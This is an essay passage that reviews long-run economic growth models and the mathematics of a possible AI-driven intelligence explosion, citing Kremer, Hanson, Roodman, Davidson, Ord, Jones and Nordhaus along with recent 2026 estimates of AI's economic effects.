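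Kremer's best evidence compares separate regions rather than fitting a curve through time. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World. The larger places could start with more people, so on Kremer's theory they should have advanced faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, and on Flinders Island everyone had died out. But five places are a very small sample, and the Old World also had more plants and animals worth domesticating.

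Separate evidence supports the Malthusian part of the loop. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that better land and technology had led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones.

Kremer's fuller model also explains why hyperbolic population growth had to end. Because women can have only so many children, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow. Incomes then rise, and above a certain income people choose smaller families, so population growth slows without famine or overcrowding.

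Even before that, population size may not fully explain growth. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) presents a related model that reproduces thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a sudden take-off. The most important cause of the take-off in the model is that inventors came to keep a larger share of what their inventions produced. If that is correct, the date of the Industrial Revolution depended heavily on laws and institutions, and nobody could have predicted it from population data alone.

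### One smooth curve or a few jumps?

Since people no longer use all their economic gains to raise more children, output is now a better measure than population. Paul Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since the year 0. The right-hand column shows how long each doubling would have taken under hyperbolic growth, starting from the same first doubling.

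| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Years if each took half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | about 600 | 500 |
| 1765 | 200 | 250 |
| 1860 | 100 | 125 |
| 1900 | 40 | 63 |
| 1940 | 40 | 31 |
| 1960 | 20 | 16 |
| 1975 | 15 | 8 |
| 1995 | 20 | 4 |

The match is striking up to about 1960. After 1975, doublings took longer again, and the one after 1995 took more than 20 years. The series in the right-hand column would have reached infinity in 2000.

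The output figures are weaker evidence than they look, because those for ancient times are largely derived from population estimates. Christiano took the figures from the economic historian Brad DeLong. DeLong (1998) built his long series on Kremer's population estimates and, for periods without income records, inferred income per person from population growth.

Hanson, who had argued with Vinge about whether people could understand superhuman minds, used DeLong's series to interpret history differently. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes a few long eras of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as a reference point for the time before humans, though he admitted that it isn't directly comparable with economic output.

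| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Another speed-up of the same size would give an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Earlier eras each multiplied output by a few hundred, so at that pace the next era could last only about four months. Hanson later predicted in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, that within a century or so the economy would switch, in less than five years, to doubling at least once a month.

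These numbers come from very few eras, and Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change. They also depend on how one divides up the past. Hanson tried a second version with four economic eras instead of three, and it fitted almost as well. In that version the present doubling time is 15 years, and the next one could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The timing of the change is also uncertain. Based on how much the economy grew in earlier eras, Hanson's preferred version puts the next change in 1976 or 1996, and the other version puts it in 1963, 2032 or 2066.

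Hanson's model of successive eras fits the record much better than a smooth hyperbola does. His average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Part of that advantage comes from his model having about eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three. It has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. In his preferred version, the shift to the industrial era is gradual and reaches its halfway point in 2020, when the world economy should have been growing by more than 5% a year. It has been growing by about 3%. So the slowdown since the 1970s fits neither model well.

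The farming era is a better test because the two readings disagree about it. By Kremer's own figures, population grew by about 0.06% a year between 5000 BC and 1000 BC, by 0.12% a year over the next thousand years, and by 0.06% a year from AD 1 to 1500. Population rose from 5 million to 425 million over the whole period, but the growth rate ended where it began. If the rate were proportional to population, it would have risen many times over. Doubling every 909 years during the farming era implies steady growth of 0.08% a year, which is much closer to Kremer's figures.

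A defender of the smooth curve can point to the plagues and invasions of the period, including the Black Death, which held growth down for reasons outside the model. The end of the farming era also fits the smooth curve better than the beginning does, because growth rose slowly. Population was already growing by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, well before the steam engine, and its growth rate took another four centuries to peak.

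Hanson's reading of history as a series of separate growth modes wouldn't make a further break less likely. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky observes that this reading naturally raises the question of whether there could be a still faster mode. It would, however, change the kind of warning people would get. On a smooth curve, growth speeds up visibly for decades, while on Hanson's reading the economy can look steady until shortly before the switch.

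### How bad are the ancient data?

Historians have some Roman and Chinese censuses for the last 2,200 years. For anything earlier they rely on archaeology and anthropology, and the estimates are often little better than informed guesses. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* argued that such data can't show that growth accelerated steadily, and it set off a long debate among people who forecast AI.

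A twofold error in a single population estimate would change which reading of the farming era looks better, and an error of that size is quite possible. Kremer's table has 170 million people in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000, which is growth of 0.04% a year. If the true figure for AD 1 was half as large, growth was 0.11% a year, more than twice as fast. If it was twice as large, the population fell over the millennium.

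Kremer found that larger populations grew faster, and he argued that random errors in the estimates would tend to hide this pattern rather than create it. When historians underestimate a population, its growth over the following period looks too fast, so the errors make small populations appear to grow quickly. He was more worried that the people who compiled the estimates had filled the gaps according to some theory. He thought their theory, if they had one, was that population rose after great inventions and then levelled off, which would also have obscured the pattern.

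That is a reasonable defence of the claim that growth is much faster now than it was ten thousand years ago, which hardly anyone disputes. It is less help in establishing the exact shape of the curve, which the date of a singularity depends on. The explainer *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust von Foerster's curve and notes that one with its singularity around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well. Growth can also keep accelerating without ever reaching a singularity, as Kurzweil's double exponential shows.

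The physicists Kostya Trachenko and Alessio Zaccone recently revisited the 1960 scenario with an equation that, Zaccone told IFLScience, describes every pattern of population growth since the Neolithic (*Seen reports that the global population is set to halve by 2064*). They also used it to sketch a future in which population collapses. Zaccone stressed in Gizmodo that this was an illustration of how sensitive populations are to sudden changes, not a forecast (*The global population could crash by 2064, new model suggests*). Because the same equation can match the explosion, the slowdown and a collapse, its good fit to past growth gives no reason to expect any one of them next.

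### Roodman's range of dates

David Roodman of Open Philanthropy tried to account for uncertainty in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by including chance in his model of economic growth. In the model, a lucky century makes the economy larger, and a larger economy grows faster, so the luck affects every later century. The model therefore produces many possible histories, whereas von Foerster had drawn one curve and treated every departure from it as an error. When Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, output reached infinity in nearly all of the simulated futures, and the median date was 2047.

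Roodman took his model's projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that people can use up, the modeled economy could collapse instead of exploding.

The model addresses a weakness in the older work. In a reply to Garfinkel's essay, Roodman pointed out that any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if its proposer says nothing about how the errors behave. A forecaster has to say how likely each departure from the curve is before the data can count against it. But in the same reply, Roodman conceded that "the data are so bad" that sophisticated mathematics might give no more insight than verbal argument.

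Roodman's median estimate of 2047 deserves little confidence. At 3% growth a year, the world economy would less than double by then. For the estimate to be right, growth would have to accelerate sharply within about two decades, and Roodman's equations don't identify what would cause that.

### Could AI restore the loop?

Income per person in the richest economies has grown by roughly 2% a year for about a century and a half, after speeding up from around 0.5% a year during the nineteenth century. Taken alone, this period of steady growth shows no sign of a singularity. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that it is unclear how to weigh the long acceleration against the recent lack of one.

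Kremer's loop can account for both the acceleration and the later steady growth, with one change that he took from Charles Jones. The change is to assume that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so that a steady rate of technological progress requires a steadily growing number of researchers. While extra output led to more people, the number of inventors rose faster and faster, and growth accelerated. Once richer people began having fewer children, population and the number of researchers still grew, but no longer in response to output, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate.

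Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, used this explanation in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) to argue that a further break could occur. If AI could do the work that people do, an economy could again turn output into workers by building more computers, without waiting twenty years for each new worker to grow up.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that machines and buildings account for a third of production and human labour for the rest. Doubling the machines and buildings then raises output by only about a quarter, so investment alone soon adds little growth. If machines can also do the labour, doubling them doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in the next doubling. If technology also improves along the way, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth becomes hyperbolic again.

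Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the economy would double about every two years and eight months. He put the probability of this happening by 2100 at more than 10% and called it plausible but far from certain. Hanson forecast much faster growth. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow more in one month than an economy at Davidson's threshold would in five years.

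This is the best case that economic history offers for a further break in the growth trend, because it does not depend on the exact shape of the growth curve in ancient times. It assumes that growth accelerated over the long run, which is well established, and that the acceleration stopped because people stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI Impacts similarly argues that as long as the economy depends on human workers, doubling times much shorter than ten or twenty years would require radical changes in fertility, but that this limit might not apply if machines could replace those workers.

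The evidence for the second requirement is weaker. Birth rates fell as growth levelled off, but much else changed in the same period, including the spread of schooling and the move from farms to factories and then to services. If growth in rich countries settled at 2% for some other reason, replacing workers with machines might not restart the acceleration. Even if Davidson's explanation is right, the argument applies only to AI that can do nearly everything workers do. A few jobs that only people could do, or a shortage of land or energy, might hold back the whole economy, and economists disagree about how seriously to take this possibility.

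Economic history also can't be used to date a singularity, because the date depends on when such AI arrives, and ten thousand years of population figures have no bearing on that. The feedback loop might close sooner in AI research than in the whole economy, because AI research needs few factories and no farmland, and the AI it produces can do more of the research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), written a month before von Foerster's doomsday, notes that the world's population was still finite, but that hyperbolic growth was back "as a hypothesis about software".

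## The intelligence explosion and its mathematics

I. J. Good proposed the hypothesis about software in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The equations that researchers now use to study the hypothesis came later.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good's ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design even better machines. In the passage that Ord quotes, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called the machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

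No ultraintelligent machine was built by the predicted date, but this doesn't count against the argument, which is about what follows the first such machine and not when it arrives. The argument does have a gap. A machine that is a better designer than the people who built it should be able to improve on itself, and so should its successor. But the argument doesn't establish how large these improvements would be, and an endless series of ever smaller ones could add up to very little.

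In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt the argument as a series of premises, using his labels AI, AI+ and AI++ for machines of human, superhuman and vastly superhuman intelligence:

1. People will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers qualified each premise by ruling out "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He defended the second premise by arguing that people will probably build AI with a method they can extend, so that improving the method produces a better machine. Scanning and copying a human brain may not be such a method, because the copy might be as intelligent as the original without showing anyone how to make a better one.

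The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chalmers supported it with a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If each gain is instead half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations follow.

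Chalmers knew that "10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. He allowed any self-amplifying capacity to replace intelligence in his argument, as long as other important abilities increase with it.

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it doesn't determine how fast intelligence grows. If each generation takes a year to build and is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows exponentially at 10% a year. The growth rate rises only if the gains get larger or the generations take less time to build.

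### When growth reaches infinity

Let A measure how good AI systems are at AI research. The simplest model of the feedback loop makes the growth of A depend on its current level:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is how much A gains per unit of time, and k is a constant. If p is 1, the gain is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially. If p is ½, A has to quadruple before the gain doubles, so A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls.

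If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The bank account whose interest rate rises with its balance is an example, with p equal to 2. Each doubling takes 1/2^(p−1) times as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite after a time of 1/(g(p − 1)), where g is the growth rate at the start.

The point at which A becomes infinite may still be a very long way off. If A initially grows by 10% a year, it becomes infinite after 10 years if p is 2, 100 years if p is 1.1, and 1,000 years if p is 1.01.

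### From researchers to software

Recent models derive p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how researchers produce ideas:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

In Jones's version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work and the difficulty of coordinating researchers. If λ is ½, for example, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

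Because β is positive, steady growth needs ever more researchers, and in Jones's economy they come from a growing population.

AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is L = CA, where C is the computing power available and A is now the efficiency of the software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with CA gives:

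dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this reduces to the simple model with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A doubles the research workforce, which multiplies its output by 2^λ, but also makes the next improvement harder by a factor of 2^β. Growth runs away if the increase in output is larger than the increase in difficulty.

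The AI workforce could be enormous from the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a single word). AI systems used an average of about 500,000 tokens on a set of AI research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the daily output by that average gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands employed by the leading companies. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. Their estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

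### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and p is 1.39. They take a recent estimate that better software halves the computation needed to train a system of given ability every 4.5 months, which is a continuously compounded growth rate of 15.4% a month. The formula for the date then gives 1/(0.154 × 0.39), or about 16.65 months after AI takes over all the research.

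| Doublings completed | Improvement in software | Months since the start | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 3.9 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 12.3 | 31 days |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 15.5 | 8 days |
| 20 | 1 million times | 16.57 | 13 hours |
| 30 | 1 billion times | 16.64 | 52 minutes |

The first doubling takes 3.9 months rather than 4.5 because growth speeds up during it. Li and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, A becomes infinite after 19 months. Chan and colleagues make the same assumption and find that progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

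They don't expect infinite progress. Some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited, so the model must fail before the date it gives. The last rows of the table suggest it fails well before then, since Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can now take three months or more.

### Why λ came out above 1

A λ of 1.40 is above Jones's ceiling of 1. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers made each other more productive rather than getting in each other's way.

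The number is an average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. Computing power was growing rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from faster and larger experiments. The count can also miss people in neighbouring fields whose work helped.

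For example, suppose research output depends on the number of authors with an exponent of 0.6 and on computing power for experiments with an exponent of 0.4. If the number of authors doubled while computing power quadrupled, output would rise by a factor of 2^0.6 × 4^0.4 = 2^1.4. Someone who counted only the authors would conclude that λ was 1.4, although doubling the authors alone would have raised output by a factor of only 2^0.6. With λ at 0.6 and β still at 1.01, r would be about 0.6 and the feedback would die out.

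These exponents are invented, and the objection would be weaker if better software reduced the computing power each experiment needs as well as adding researchers, which it might. But the example shows that whether an explosion occurs at all, and not only when, can depend on how the modeller treats computing power. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

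### Efficiency is not intelligence

Defining A as efficiency avoids having to measure intelligence, but Ord points out that the model then describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing while their ability stays fixed. He suggests treating the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent.

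That is probably right if enough ordinary researchers can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead models capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Gains in efficiency act like adding more automated researchers, while gains in capability let them do new kinds of work.

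If extra workers are a poor substitute for talent, the equations may overstate the effect of a labour explosion and understate the effect of gains in capability. Chan and colleagues allow that capability gains could have a larger effect, and they admit that nobody knows how best to combine the two kinds of progress into a single A.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating of chess strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Ord observes that a true singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale than acceleration is, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

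### Generation time

All these equations assume that improvements feed back continuously. Real AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of each round the "generation time", by analogy with the spread of a disease or a nuclear chain reaction.

Solomonoff's 1985 model of computer speeds assumes a generation time that starts at two years and halves each round. Hans Moravec later found that infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time even if the generation time falls much more slowly. If the first generation takes two years and the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, ½, 2/9 and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation works only n times as fast, the times are 2 years, 1 year, ⅔ and so on. These also shrink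 towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. A thousand generations take 15 years and a million take 29, but infinitely many cannot fit into any finite time.

Ord turns this into a general theorem. In a process that moves in steps, a quantity reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two things are true:

- The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.
- The gains from each round add up to more than any finite amount.

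A singularity requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that A grows without limit. If generation times shrink only as 1/n, their total is infinite, so there is no singularity even if A is multiplied by 2^A in each round. If they shrink as 1/n^1.01, their total is finite, so there is a singularity even if each round adds only 1/n to A. To reach infinity by a given date, a curve must become vertical. Each step has a finite height, so the steps must become ever narrower.

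A case with p = 2 shows how much difference this makes. Let A start at 1 and let k be 1 per generation. In the continuous equation, A becomes infinite after one generation. If each generation instead adds A² to A in one step, A is only 2 at that point. It then grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and reaches about ten trillion after the sixth generation, which takes a year and a half if each generation lasts three months. Growth in steps never makes A infinite, but it might still be too fast for that to reassure people living through it.

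Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which better software enlarges the research workforce only after a delay. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents the singularity. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the number of times the software has doubled eventually itself doubles about every 6.4 months.

The question is then how short a generation can get. Ord's examples range from seconds, for redesigning the software that surrounds a fixed model, to decades, for replacing the most advanced way of making chips. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects their improvements to run out quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a more hopeful view of the longer loops. Better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so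 AI might keep shortening them and progress might keep accelerating.

Ord accepts that this could happen to some extent but thinks generation times will almost certainly reach a minimum. He describes how an explosion might then unfold if each round improves A by a constant factor. Growth would begin at today's exponential rate, speed up as machines took over and rounds got shorter, and settle at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter. It would later level off as A approached some limit. The model of accelerating growth would fit only while generation times were falling.

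Accelerating growth does not by itself imply a singularity. If AI systems improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, an economist using the simple equation might conclude that growth was heading for one. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, A would be multiplied by about 80 million in two years and still be finite at every date. Ord therefore suggests that the leading AI companies report their generation times. He adds that a tenfold speed-up might be dangerous enough even without a singularity or a change in the shape of the curve, because it would put a decade of progress into each year.

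### Can millions of researchers work at once?

Jones's equation also assumes that adding researchers can speed up progress without limit. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the team, they couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually in several rounds.

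Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better tools, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise the limit, but developing them is itself research. If the limit rises at least as fast as the workforce, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate once rather than indefinitely.

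An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a runaway on fixed inputs. Nobody has measured how fast this limit rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when additional agents start duplicating work. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share everything they do. But he thinks they are currently too alike, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

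### Linked fields of research

The feedback discussed so far runs through software alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

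Suppose, as a simplified case, that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that the two fields have the same λ and β. When software and chips both become twice as good, the AI workforce becomes four times as large, because there is twice as much computing power and each unit runs twice as many researchers. But research in each field has become harder only by the factor for one doubling. Growth therefore runs away if r is above ½, instead of 1, so two fields that would not have runaway growth alone can have it together. In practice, the chip loop would be slower because factories have to make the new chips before anyone can use them.

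Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated. It reached a singularity within six years. They found that tasks AI can't yet do would not prevent this if automation advanced fast enough. That condition is important because, as Chan and colleagues point out, there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

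*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends the same reasoning to companies. Its central quantity compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When this quantity is below 1, the effect of each improvement fades from one development cycle to the next. If companies share improvements, the quantity can be above 1 for the industry as a whole even though it is not above 1 for any single company. Measurements inside one company could then miss a runaway already happening across the industry.

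### How uncertain the date stays

The worked example gives a single date because it treats progress as perfectly smooth. Li and colleagues replaced this with a model in which improvements arrive at random, but more often as the software gets better. Whether a singularity happens still depends only on whether r is above 1, but chance greatly affects when it happens. This table uses the same λ, β and starting growth rate as the worked example.

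| Each improvement makes software better by | Average time to infinity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If progress depends on a few breakthroughs rather than many small improvements, one slow breakthrough can delay the whole process, because there are too few waits for the short and long ones to cancel out.

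Forecasts don't become more precise, relative to the time left, as the singularity approaches. When each improvement doubles the quality of the software, there is a 90% probability that the time left is between about 2 and 7 times the expected wait for the next doubling. If that wait is a month, the singularity is probably 2 to 7 months away, and the range shrinks to 2 to 7 days if the wait is a day. Li and colleagues calculate that, to have a 95% chance of being ready, a response that takes a year to prepare must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their worked example, the expected doubling time has already fallen to 4.5 months when full automation begins.

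It could also take a long time to recognise that growth is accelerating. Li and colleagues imagine an observer with much better information than real observers have, who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting rate and knows exactly what acceleration would look like. To tell acceleration from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way, this observer would need to see nine doublings, which take about 17 months on average. Probably only one to three months would then remain. With improvements of 1% each, the observer would need to see 130 of them but would have an answer after 6.6 months, with about ten months left.

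All these figures assume that r is known. Li and colleagues also treat r as uncertain, spreading it over a range that matches one published estimate, from about 0.7 to 2.1. This gives roughly a one in four chance that r is 1 or less, in which case no singularity occurs. If r is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of a wait longer than five years and a 7% chance of one longer than ten. The average wait in these cases is infinite, even though a singularity is certain in each of them, because the wait grows without limit as r gets closer to 1. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations of the model, not as forecasts of AI development.

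## The case for gradual change

Models of an intelligence explosion assume that AI does all or nearly all of the research. Many economists expect people to keep doing some essential tasks for decades, and argue that those tasks will limit how fast the rest of the economy can grow. AI could then transform the economy gradually, without a sharp threshold.

### The tasks left to people

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's time, while factory workers now produce far more. If musicians' pay keeps up with factory workers' pay, concerts become steadily more expensive relative to factory goods. An economy can therefore spend a growing share of its income on the work that improves slowest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. They argued that growth may depend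 more on tasks that are essential and hard to improve than on those an economy does well.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose output Y requires an amount M of a task that machines do and an amount H of a task that people do. With an elasticity of ½, Jones and Tonetti's formula becomes:

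Y = 1 / (1/M + 1/H)

| Machine task (M) | Human task (H) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.98 |
| unlimited | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying the machine task by 100 doesn't quite double output, and nothing that happens to machines can raise output above 2.

However, people who used to do the machine task can move to the other one. If that doubles H to 4, the ceiling also doubles, to 4. With many equally important tasks, the same formula gives a ceiling of 100 times the original output once machines do 90% of them, and 10,000 times once they do 99%. This assumes that machines supply unlimited amounts of the automated tasks and that displaced workers can do the remaining ones equally well. A hundredfold rise requires growth of less than 5% a year if it takes a century, but about 26% if it takes 20 years. Bottlenecks therefore make change gradual only if automation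 also spreads slowly.

History suggests that rapid gains in computing power need not speed up economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The US economy kept growing at about 2% a year over that half-century.

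Jones and Tonetti estimate that, on any given task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. But most of the benefit came from handing more tasks to machines. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, and machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth in US private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic".

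They then projected the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even a model built to show how bottlenecks limit growth can therefore produce a singularity, but only when machines take over the last weak links.

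The dispute is mostly about how soon that could happen. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. The pace of automation also determines the outcome in the model by Davidson and colleagues.

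Weak links do less to prevent harm than to prevent rapid growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking a single link can break a chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before AI can run a factory.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs of a singularity in US economic data. He argues that a singularity depends on whether information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. If it can't, improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to the economy.

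In the two-task example, raising the elasticity from ½ to 2 changes the formula to Y = (√M + √H)². When M rises from 2 to 200, output now rises from 8 to 242, and it has no upper limit. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 in which capital improves by 10% a year. Growth was modest for decades but became extremely fast after about 70 years. Almost all income eventually went to the owners of capital, but wages also soared because total income grew faster than labour's share shrank.

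Nordhaus drew up six tests from this model, and defined the singularity as the point when growth passes 20% a year.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Not met: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Met, but a singularity is about a century away |
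| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Not met |
| Information technology's share of all capital | Rising | Met, but a singularity is over a century away |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss gains from computing | Not met |

Nordhaus counted only two tests as positive, and both results were weak. He also found that consumers were shifting their spending slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest. A shift towards those goods would raise overall growth.

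These tests are useful because they could have come out differently, but they apply to only one kind of singularity. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson notes that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore has no loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Nordhaus recognised that such a loop would set superintelligence apart from earlier technology, since machines would take over the work of automating tasks.

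His dates also come from extending slow trends in a straight line. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% in about 2100. That calculation assumes the trend won't accelerate, which is the point in dispute.

### The economy in 2026

Nordhaus wanted economists to keep tracking the evidence, and the latest evidence still favours gradual change. In 2025 many people thought that American economic growth depended on AI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that growth in early 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without investment in data centres and related technology.

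That figure leaves out a category of spending, but it doesn't show what would have happened without that spending. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how much the buildout had raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to US output, so the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the stock market boom that came with it, which made people richer and more willing to spend, doubled the effect to 0.6%.

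The model may understate the effect. Furman warns in *What If?* that it tends to show small responses to any change, partly because economists estimated its equations using data from calmer times. His simulation measures what companies and households spend because of AI, but not what AI helps people produce. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

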